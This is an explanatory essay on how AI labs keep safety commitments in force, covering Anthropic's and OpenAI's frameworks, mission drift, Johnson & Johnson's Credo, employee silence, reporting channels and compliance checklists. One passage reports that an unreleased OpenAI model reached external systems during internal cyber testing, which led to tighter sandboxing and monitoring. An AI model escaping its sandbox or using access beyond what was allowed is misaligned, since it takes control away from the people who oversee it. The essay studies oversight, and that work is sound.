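# How AI labs keep safety commitments in force between crises: internal reviews, power checks, rehearsals and financial planning

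## What AI labs promise about safety, and how promises weaken in quiet periods

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, about how they will handle severe risks from those models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

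California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to write and publish such frameworks, as Anthropic notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), but much of their content remains voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current law. A company can rewrite its own voluntary promises, so their strength depends on the company's internal arrangements for keeping them.

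A safety commitment is a lab's public statement that it will take or avoid specific actions to reduce these risks, in terms clear enough that someone could later check whether it did. There are four kinds of commitment, and some are much more binding than others.

### Rules, resources, procedures and goals

A release rule makes a model's launch depend on a condition. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, the duty starts during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI first classed a model as Critical in September 2026. *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit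 them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards.

A release rule has more force than any other kind of commitment because it can stop a product, but that force depends heavily on the meaning of words like "sufficiently". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI specifies no level of assurance for its safeguards, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

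A promise of resources commits money, staff or computing power. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to "resource and complete" a set of ambitious information security research projects it calls moonshots. The promise specifies no budget or headcount, so an outsider would have trouble telling a well-funded project from a token one.

A procedure specifies who does what and when. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. It also promises to update its board quarterly on staff reports of possible breaches, and to have an outside party review its procedural compliance about once a year. Procedures are easy to check, since a report either appeared or it didn't, but a company can also easily follow them without making anything safer.

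A public goal is an aim that a lab announces and grades itself against, without promising to reach it. Anthropic lists its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and states that they are not hard commitments. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two goals by launching its security moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

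The distinction between the four matters because a lab can drop one and keep the others under the same title. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), GovAI distinguishes the original RSP's commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place from its procedural commitments, such as appointing a responsible officer. The February 2026 rewrite kept the officer but replaced the general commitment to pause with narrower, conditional ones.

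### Who is responsible

A company's board of directors holds the highest formal authority and can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did to Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects directors and whose members, by design, have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSO and the chief executive together give final approval to Risk Reports and the deployment plans that follow from them.

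OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of internal safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership then makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety decisions. These arrangements can be weaker than they look. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, observed that OpenAI's chief executive controlled who sat on the SAG, while the board relied on the SAG for the information it needed to check the chief executive.

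### How a commitment weakens without anyone dropping it

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organisation away from its stated purpose without an open decision to abandon it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when California sued OpenAI in 2026, the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. This is only an allegation. Drift is hard to see and harder to prove, because the case has to be built from many small decisions rather than a single one.

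The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described one mechanism in their 1977 article "Institutionalized Organizations". They argued that organisations adopt offices, policies and procedures partly because outsiders expect respectable organisations to have them. This formal structure brings legitimacy, which helps organisations attract money and recruits and avoid interference. But the structure often conflicts with the demands of daily work. Managers cope by keeping the structure visible while letting the work proceed differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It can last for decades without anyone lying, because people avoid looking closely. Goals stay vague, evaluators check whether the right steps took place instead of whether they achieved anything, and colleagues assume one another's competence.

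A decoupled AI lab would have a safety officer, a framework and punctual reports, but it would set its launch dates by what competitors were doing. It would also pass many inspections. The yearly outside review that Anthropic promises covers procedural compliance and "not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass even if the procedures affected no decisions. Better evidence against decoupling is costly work that a lab would not have done without the rule. Anthropic says its RSP pushed it to build more accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen user inputs and model answers for dangerous content. In May 2025 it activated the stricter set of safeguards that includes them. The account of its motive is the company's own, but outsiders can test the safeguards.

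Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, found a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Engineers had known about damage to O-rings since a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they reviewed the evidence, found reasons to think the damage was tolerable, recorded the risk as acceptable and went on to the next launch. As shuttles returned safely, the engineers judged new damage against what they had already accepted and relied less on the original design as a standard.

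Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which each tolerated exception becomes the next baseline. She found that people mostly followed the rules at every step, contrary to the popular story that managers knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Schedules and budgets had already shaped what everyone regarded as reasonable.

The equivalent at a lab might be a safety test that a team skips, for a decent reason, to make a launch date. Nothing bad happens, and the next team short of time sees the test as optional. Decoupling can exist from the day a company adopts a policy, whereas normalisation develops only after a run of exceptions that turned out fine. A lab is worse placed than NASA in one respect, because a skipped test leaves no evidence, while NASA's engineers could examine charred rubber after each flight.

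### Why quiet periods are dangerous

Safeguards use resources and slow work every week, and someone in the company answers for each of these burdens. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An overhead like that delays a research lead's jobs and raises the bill a finance chief receives. A release review holds up something that a product manager has already promised to customers. Anthropic concedes that the work on its own Roadmap sometimes demands sacrifices from several teams and can be "at cross-purposes" with the company's short-term need to compete and sell.

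A safeguard's benefit has no such group of supporters, because it consists of incidents that did not happen. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lab's risk of a severe incident each year is 2% without a certain safeguard and 1% with it. The chance of five incident-free years is then about 90% (0.98⁵) without the safeguard and about 95% (0.99⁵) with it. Five calm years are nearly as likely either way, so they give the lab almost no evidence about whether the safeguard works, even though it has halved the risk. The lab does, however, have a full record of what it spent on the safeguard in those years.

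An incident shifts the balance toward safety for a while. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing, the company tightened its sandboxing, network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and started on another version of the Preparedness Framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. Later it signed agreements that give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, what ITPro describes as deep access to its internal models and systems. These steps are substantial, but OpenAI took them under intense scrutiny and political pressure. Maintaining safeguards will be harder if a year passes without a break-in and monitoring still uses computing power that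 a research team wants.

### Erosion or learning

A weaker rule is not always worse. When Anthropic wrote its first RSP, language models were essentially chat interfaces; by 2026 they browsed the web, ran code and carried out long tasks by themselves. Some of the early rules turned out to fit badly. Anthropic found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, Anthropic could no longer confidently say the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Keeping a bad rule can also lead to decoupling, because staff tend to work around requirements they think are pointless.

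The frameworks were also open to revision from the start. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views, wrote that the company had always been able to revise its RSP, but he acknowledged that people could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

It can be hard to tell whether a lab is weakening a commitment or learning from experience, as one small case shows. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic said its teams had used the extra days to improve elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work. This closely resembles the NASA sequence on a small scale, with a missed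 limit, a review, a reassuring finding and then a looser limit, but it could also be a case of a company noticing that a deadline was harming its tests, admitting this publicly and correcting the deadline.

The timing counts against Anthropic, because a change made after a breach deserves more suspicion than one made before a lab has trouble complying. The size of the change also counts against it, since a week's grace would have covered the three-day delay, but the company doubled the interval. In its favour, Anthropic's stated reason concerned the rule's purpose, which was good testing, and later evidence could support or refute that reason. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. If evaluations on the six-month schedule routinely included these techniques,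 the extension achieved what Anthropic said it would. If they still lacked them, or ran late again, the extension would be better described as erosion of the commitment.

Other signs appear only over time. Honest learning ought to tighten rules some of the time, and the RSP's record is mixed. In April 2026 the LTBT gained the power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. In July Anthropic stopped guaranteeing the fully unredacted reports to all regular-clearance staff and guaranteed them to at least 200 employees instead, citing the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. Who approves a change also matters, because a manager whose launch was delayed by the old rule is a poor judge of whether that rule was badly designed. A reviewer also has to compare the current text with the original, because a series of changes that each look trivial can add up to a large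 one. Anthropic has set itself a similar standard for its Roadmap, saying it will strive not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. The word "simply" leaves the company plenty of discretion, but it should still give readers another reason for lowering a goal.

Organisations can protect their mission from drift in several ways. A values review identifies conflicts between mission and business before people stop noticing them. A compliance review compares what the lab did with what it wrote down. Tracing who actually decides whether a model is released shows whether the safety bodies have real or only formal authority. Rules on appointment and removal determine whether those decision-makers can refuse a launch without losing their posts. If a lab fixes triggers in advance, it doesn't have to work out its limits while racing competitors, and rules for changing those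 triggers make it harder to weaken them unnoticed. Rehearsals let executives find out, while little is at stake, whether they would really make the decisions they have committed to on paper. Financial planning gives a lab enough runway, the time before its cash runs out, to afford a delay when its own rules require one.

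## Bringing conflicts between mission and business into the open

A written rule only helps with the conflicts its writers foresaw. A lab can follow its safety framework exactly and still accept a customer or a deadline that conflicts with its stated purpose, and the employees who notice first may doubt that anyone wants to hear about it. A company can respond by holding a values review, in which managers debate such conflicts openly, and by giving employees a safe way to report them. AI labs are young, so the best-known values review comes from an older company, the American healthcare firm Johnson & Johnson.

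### The Credo challenge

Robert Wood Johnson, a member of Johnson & Johnson's founding family, wrote its Credo in 1943, just before the company went public. The short statement puts responsibility to patients, doctors and nurses first and responsibility to stockholders last. It hung on office walls for three decades while the company expanded worldwide. By then, James Burke, the company's president and soon to be its chief executive, worried that many newer managers did not see the Credo's value as a guide.

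James Burke brought about 25 Johnson & Johnson managers together for a meeting he called the Credo challenge. In an interview quoted in Johnson & Johnson's *James E. Burke, 1925* (2012), he recalled telling them that displaying the Credo without believing in it was "an act of pretension", and that anyone who didn't believe in it should throw it away. Over two days, the managers went through every section and had to recommend scrapping the document, changing it or committing to it as it stood. Santoro (2013), in *It's time for J&J to challenge the Credo...again*, adds that in these filmed meetings senior executives openly questioned whether they could run a profitable business while following the Credo. An overwhelming majority voted to keep its philosophy and change some of its wording. The meeting was one of a series that Johnson & Johnson dates to 1975.

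The exercise was meaningful because managers could choose to drop the Credo. Managers who are simply asked whether they support their company's values can't politely say no. Burke made it acceptable to say that the values cost too much, so those who voted to keep them had taken a position in front of colleagues who could hold them to it. But they were also voting in front of Burke, who wanted the Credo to survive and would soon run the company. The result he described was also limited, since agreeing on a philosophy and some new wording is much less than deciding to withdraw a product or spend more on quality control.

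### The Tylenol recall

The Credo challenge became famous after 1982, when someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, Johnson & Johnson's best-selling painkiller, and killed seven people in the Chicago area. The company recalled every Tylenol capsule in the country. The Atlantic's *What Was Volkswagen Thinking* (2016) makes the boldest claim for the meetings, which it dates to 1979. It says the company's choices in the crisis "weren't really decisions" because they followed almost automatically from the signal Burke had sent. Burke was on a plane when the news broke, and by the time he landed, employees were already ordering Tylenol off the shelves.

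*The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982), a magazine account from the time, gives a very different version. In this account, Burke was at headquarters on the morning of Thursday 30 September, chatting with the company's president, when a colleague barged in with the news. The company spent the first day working out what had happened, and its early recalls covered particular manufacturing lots. By Monday Burke was arguing for a recall of all Extra-Strength capsules. The FBI objected that this would show the poisoner he could bring a major corporation to its knees, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought a recall might cause more public anxiety than it relieved. On Tuesday, after an apparent copycat poisoning in California, the FDA agreed that the company had to recall all Tylenol capsules, about 31 million bottles.

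This took five days and a second poisoning. McNeil was the subsidiary that made Tylenol, and Burke said that "it was hard to convince the McNeil people" that cost didn't matter. In 1982 he attributed the decisions to the parent company's size, which let it absorb a loss that would have made them much tougher for a separate Tylenol business.

The recall was also less of a sacrifice than it looks. Tylenol had supplied 15% to 20% of the company's profits, and the recall cost about $100 million before tax. But sales had at first dropped by 80%, so much of the stock on the shelves had already lost value. Burke was also worried about the Johnson & Johnson name. Fewer than 1% of consumers had connected it with Tylenol before the poisonings, but more than 47% did afterwards. The recall served both patients' safety and the company's long-term interest. Deciding whether to keep selling capsules, which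 were easier to tamper with than solid tablets, was a harder test. The company brought them back in tamper-resistant packaging and stopped selling them only after another woman died of cyanide poisoning in 1986.

The Credo still deserves some credit, because Burke pressed for a wide recall while two federal agencies were advising against it, which fits a document that puts patients first. It's much harder to credit the meetings. Burke believed in the Credo before he called them, so he might have acted the same way without them, and the resistance he met at McNeil suggests that the commitment had not spread to everyone who mattered. The meetings may well have helped, but we can't establish that from a single success recounted mostly by the company and its admirers.

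### The company's later record

If the Credo challenge changed Johnson & Johnson permanently, its less famous decisions should show it. Santoro credits the Credo with the Tylenol response but finds it "missing in action" a generation later. In 2007 the company cut its corporate quality and control staff by 35%. Between September 2009 and July 2010 McNeil, the subsidiary that makes Tylenol, made seven recalls covering more than 136 million bottles of medicine. A former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission said in a court affidavit that the staff who set business strategy were also responsible for managing quality and risk. The company maintained that the defective products had seriously injured no one, and William Weldon, then chief executive, said the lapses were unrelated.

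Santoro called for a new Credo challenge. The company replied that management teams regularly tested themselves against the Credo and that Weldon's successor, Alex Gorsky, had held sessions like Burke's. *All Executives at Johnson & Johnson Are Annually Measured* (Feloni, 2018) also describes a yearly survey in which the entire company rated senior leaders against the Credo, and regular sessions in which executives worked through case studies. Either such sessions were already being held under Weldon and did not protect the quality staff, or the company had let a celebrated practice lapse during a quiet period, when it should have guarded against neglect.

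The opioid and talc cases are larger but less clear as evidence. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million for its part in the opioid epidemic, then cut the sum to $465 million because he had miscalculated, according to Fierce Pharma's *Johnson & Johnson scores reversal of landmark $465M opioid ruling in Oklahoma*. *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (Miller, 2021) reported that the state's supreme court threw out the award by five votes to one. The court held that the judge had misread public nuisance law, which does not mean that the company had marketed its opioids responsibly. The company also joined three drug distributors in a $26 billion national settlement.

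In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson proposed to pay $5.5 billion to end the remaining lawsuits by people who say its talcum powder gave them ovarian cancer, provided that at least 95% of the claimants accept (ABC News, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*, 2026). There are about 76,000 lawsuits. The company has won some trials and faced some large awards against it in others (Nation Thailand, *J&J proposes US$5.5bn settlement for ovarian talc claims*). One jury found that it had not been negligent in selling talc (Law360, *J&J Cleared Of Talc Liability In LA Bellwether Trial*). The company denies that its talc contained asbestos or caused cancer.

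What managers knew and disclosed is better evidence of whether they followed the Credo than the settlement sums, because a settlement is not an admission. In 2018 Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that some tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos in the company's talc, and that the company had not told regulators or the public about them. Johnson & Johnson called the report false and misleading. If Reuters was right, the company already had an asbestos problem while Burke's managers were debating their duty to mothers and patients.

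An AI lab that copies the Credo challenge should therefore use it to decide something concrete. Managers can sincerely reaffirm a mission and approve a cut to the testing team on the same day, because nobody has put the two on the same agenda. The meeting would be more useful if managers started with the year's budget changes, delayed safety projects and disputed contracts, and said which of them they would defend as consistent with the mission.

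### Novo Nordisk's facilitators

Since the 1990s, Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, has employed experienced professionals, called facilitators, to visit its units and check whether staff follow its stated values. Mette Morsing and Dennis Oswald described the system in "Sustainable Leadership", a 2009 case study.

The facilitators visit every unit of the company in rotation, about once every three years, so a visit does not imply that anyone has complained. They usually travel in pairs. They read the unit's documents, interview its managers and a selection of its staff, and compare the answers with one another and with the company's written principles. Where practice falls short, they agree with the unit's manager on a corrective action and a deadline, and later check that the manager has carried it out. Senior executives and the board receive a summary of patterns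 across units.

Facilitators have a big advantage over a suggestion box because they go and ask. An employee who would never file a complaint may answer a direct question from a visitor who doesn't control her pay. The number of people interviewed matters a good deal. Suppose 10 people in a unit of 200 know about a skipped safety test. The chance that at least one of them is interviewed is about 66% if facilitators choose 20 people at random, and about 90% if they choose 40. These are upper limits on the chance of hearing about the test, because someone who knows must also be willing to say so. Facilitators should also choose the interviewees themselves, since a manager with something to hide would pick different people.

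Visits like these can miss serious problems. In 2017 Novo Nordisk's American subsidiary agreed to pay about $59 million to settle claims that its sales staff had played down a cancer warning on Victoza, a diabetes drug. In 2023 the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association suspended the company's membership for two years over how it had promoted a weight-loss drug. Nobody knows how many similar problems the facilitators caught early, so these failures don't show whether the system is worthwhile. They do suggest that facilitators employed by the company are better placed to correct a local unit than to challenge a sales strategy that senior executives favour.

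A handful of people could run the same process at a lab. They might ask an evaluation team when it last cut a test short, or a salesperson when the company last turned down a deal on principle, and ask to see the emails. Asking whether people believe in the mission would produce much less, since nearly everyone at an AI lab will say yes.

### Why employees keep quiet

Visits every few years leave long gaps, when a company depends on employees to come forward, and many don't. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals for "An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence" (2003). Of these, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Fear of damaging relationships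 was a reason for 27.5%, the belief that speaking up would make no difference for 25%, and fear of punishment for 22.5%.

Fear of formal retaliation, which most whistleblower policies address, came only fourth on that list. The sample was a small group of part-time business students, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. James Detert and Amy Edmondson reached a compatible result in nearly 200 interviews at a large technology company, where about half of the employees interviewed felt it was not safe to speak up. Their paper "Implicit Voice Theories" (2011) identifies beliefs that people absorb about work in general and carry from job to job, such as that an employee needs solid data or a ready solution before raising a problem, or that going over a boss's head is disloyal. Such beliefs can keep people silent even under a manager who would welcome bad news.

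The fear of punishment also has some basis. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their job significantly altered. These people had exposed major frauds under their own names, so the figure overstates the risk of raising a concern privately with a safety officer.

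There is some evidence that internal reporting channels help. In "Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems" (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports to the hotlines of American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. The hotlines may not be the cause, since better-run companies may attract more reports. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a lack of reports as good news.

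### How the labs handle reports

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an employee who suspects that the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously or by name. The employee can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Without that choice, the RSO would be investigating complaints about development and deployment decisions that the RSO had approved. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

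Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct any problems it finds and document both the report and the findings. The quarterly updates to the board cover all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, so directors can see a pattern that managers have dismissed case by case. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It "may" also tell the public but is not required to.

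In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated version of its separate policy on these reports, which it had released to staff the month before. It added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. This modest change fits the research on silence well, because someone who thinks a test may have been inadequate can ask whether the rules required more without accusing a colleague or having proof. Employees who receive the unredacted Risk Reports can also object if they think the published version leaves out too much.

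The main limit of the reporting process is that it covers only possible breaches of the RSP. The 2026 rewrite turned several firm promises into goals or recommendations, so fewer commitments can now be breached. An employee who believes that a contract is wrong, but legal and permitted, has nothing to report through this process. The RSO reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with the RSP.

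OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a year in which its handling of employee concerns had hurt its reputation. The policy lets employees report suspected breaches of law or company policy to managers, the legal or human resources teams, or an anonymous hotline. It forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may go to government agencies.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or disclosing the agreement itself. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and put about $1.7 million at stake, according to the New York Times. Sam Altman said that the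 company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI removed the terms from its exit paperwork and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. It also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed the agreement. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Its current RSP requires any such clause to leave people free to raise safety concerns publicly and to disclose that the clause exists.

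### Protection in law

Both companies can rewrite these policies, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has given legal protection to those of their employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the Act.

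The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action taken, and they must brief officers and directors at least quarterly. The monthly update usefully adds to what Anthropic promises in its RSP, since a quarter of the people in the silence study had kept quiet because they expected nothing to happen. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

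The law's scope is narrow, however. It probably doesn't cover a salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing a model, because risk assessment isn't part of her job. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A lab could betray its mission in many ways that fall well below that threshold.

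### A right to a written answer

Much disagreement inside a lab involves no wrongdoing. Two competent people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe to release. A hotline is poorly suited to such disagreements because it turns them into accusations that an investigator must confirm or reject.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion, which sets out the position, the objection and the possible consequences. A senior manager appoints a panel of people who did not work on the original decision, and the employee can propose one of its members. The panel interviews those involved and writes a report. The manager then decides and gives reasons in writing, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. Staff can also refuse to endorse a document while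 it is still a draft, and their objections are attached to it for whoever signs it.

Michael Peck used the procedure in 2013. He had been the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, and he argued that new information about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the official who heard his appeal did too. The agency published the file, so outside engineers could read both his argument and the reasons for rejecting it.

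The procedure guarantees that somebody has to answer a dissenter's argument. It does not guarantee that the dissenter wins, and it may not guarantee a neutral hearing, since the manager who appoints the panel often runs the office whose position is in dispute. Time would be the obstacle for an AI lab, because the nuclear agency can take months over a case, while a lab may have only a few weeks between a model's last test and its launch. A lab could set up a standing panel, give it perhaps five working days to review a case, and send the written dissent to the people who approve the release even if the panel hasn't finished.

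### A worked case

Labs need a separate way to raise mission conflicts that break no rule. In an invented example, a licensed online casino offers a lab $40 million a year to have its model write personal messages to players. Gambling is legal where the casino operates, the lab's usage rules allow it, and the contract falls well below any threshold in the safety framework. But the contract could conflict with the lab's stated mission to build AI that benefits people.

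An engineer working on the integration notices in the test data that most of the messages go to players who have just lost heavily. She asks the policy team informally whether this breaks a rule, and two days later they tell her it doesn't. In a lab with only a compliance channel, the matter would end there, but this lab also lets her file a mission conflict. On the form, she describes what she saw, what part of the mission she thinks it strains and what she doesn't know. She doesn't have to propose a solution, because believing they need one is part of what keeps people quiet.

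A reviewer whose pay does not depend on sales has ten working days to establish the facts. He learns from the casino that the 5% of players with the heaviest losses would receive 40% of the messages. He writes two pages, and the engineer checks them for mistakes.

At the meeting, the sales director argues for the contract. He says that the players are adults gambling legally, that a competitor will take the business if the lab refuses it, and that the revenue would pay for safety research. A researcher with no stake in the deal argues against it. She says that the casino is buying the model's skill at persuasion, and that the people it persuades best will be those who can least afford to gamble. The chair asks both of them what would change their minds. The sales director says he would be troubled if players could not easily stop the messages. The reviewer has found that players have to telephone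 the casino to opt out.

The chief operating officer makes the decision, because the lab's procedure names her in advance. She offers the casino a contract that excludes the heaviest-losing players and puts an opt-out link in every message. The casino accepts, but at $26 million. She records the facts, the options and her reasons in writing, including that the lab gave up $14 million a year and that the researcher still thinks it should have refused outright. In the same record, she sets a date six months later for someone to inspect a sample of the messages. The engineer gets a copy of the record.

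Reasonable people could disagree with this outcome. Recording it makes the disagreement useful, because the lab has to explain any change in its reasoning when a second casino offers $90 million and objects to the same conditions. A board can also read the records together. If twenty mission conflicts in a row have ended with the lab taking the money on nearly the original terms, the process probably has little effect on decisions. The board would have reason to question the opposite pattern too, since a lab that refuses every difficult customer may be running out of money or hearing only about the easy cases.

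### When staff go public together

In July 2026, AI lab staff raised a concern publicly in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about how fast companies are developing the most capable models. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for freedom to speak publicly where no such route existed.

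Two years later the labs had better channels for raising concerns, but these didn't cover concerns about the pace of development. An Anthropic employee could report that the company had broken its RSP, but that policy itself says that a developer which paused while others continued might leave the world less safe. An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast therefore disagrees with the policy and has no breach to report. OpenAI's channel has a similar gap, because developing models quickly breaks neither the law nor company rules. SB 53 protects certain warnings to officials and to people inside the company, but not open letters. A manager might agree with the employee and still sincerely answer that one company can't fix the problem alone.

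A joint letter overcomes several of the reasons people stay silent. It is hard to dismiss a large group as one difficult colleague, and people who expect to be ignored individually may think a public statement will get a response. But signatories can't include confidential evidence, so the letter has to stay general. They also have to agree on the wording, which tends to remove the most specific demands, and no one at the companies has a duty to answer the letter.

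The letter could mean that internal discussion had failed, or that staff felt secure enough to disagree with their employers in public. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the signatories had raised the issue internally first and what answer they got. Anthropic's quarterly updates on staff reports would not help much, because they go to the board and concern compliance with the RSP. A lab could partly address this by letting a fixed number of employees, say 50, put a strategy question on the board's agenda and receive a written answer within a month. The employees might still publish a letter afterwards, but they would be responding to the company's actual reasons.

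## Checking whether the lab did what it promised

A compliance review checks whether a lab has kept the promises it has already made, which is a more modest task than asking the board what the lab should do next. Much of the work is clerical, but it often fails at the outset because companies word many promises so loosely that nobody could say what would count as breaking them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

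In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over four years. By the end of May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI published no usage figures to check this against.

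Even with the figures, a breach would have been hard to prove. According to Fortune's sources, it was never clear whether the team was due 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a small share at first and most of it at the end. If the compute secured by July 2023 came to 100 units, OpenAI should have given the team 20 units after one year on the first reading, 5 on the second and perhaps 1 on the third. A manager could therefore refuse a request and sincerely believe that the company was keeping its promise.

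The pledge changed in the summer of 2024, when Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. If he meant 20% of a growing total, this could be far more computing than the original pledge. But no single team now had reason to complain if the chips didn't arrive, and a generous count of safety efforts might include the computing used to run content filters on commercial products.

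### Turning promises into a checklist

A reviewer can avoid this problem by starting with an inventory of the promises in the company's frameworks, signed pledges and executives' public statements. She gives every promise its own line with an owner, a due date and a measure. In its Transparency Hub overview, Anthropic (2026) groups its voluntary commitments by area of focus because the frameworks behind them overlap. That grouping is useful to a general reader, but a reviewer needs separate lines because a theme like risk assessment can appear on track while one promise within it goes unkept.

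The owner of a commitment has to have the power to keep it. A compute pledge should therefore belong to whoever allocates the chips, because the head of the team waiting for them can only request them. OpenAI could have promised 5% of its July 2023 compute total each year, measured in chip-hours recorded by its job-scheduling software and reported to the board every quarter. The board would then have seen any shortfall by October 2023.

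Several of Anthropic's current promises are precise enough to go straight onto such a list:

| Promise | Due | What a reviewer would check | Public evidence by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | Publication dates | Reports in February and on 14 August |
| Give the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees | Each Risk Report | The access list | Internal only |
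| Update the board on staff reports of breaches | Quarterly | Board papers | Internal only |
| Commission a third-party review of procedural compliance | About once a year | The reviewer's report | None apparent |
| Beat the bug bounty at finding ways past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | A comparison of the two sets of findings | Anthropic's own summary, reporting success |

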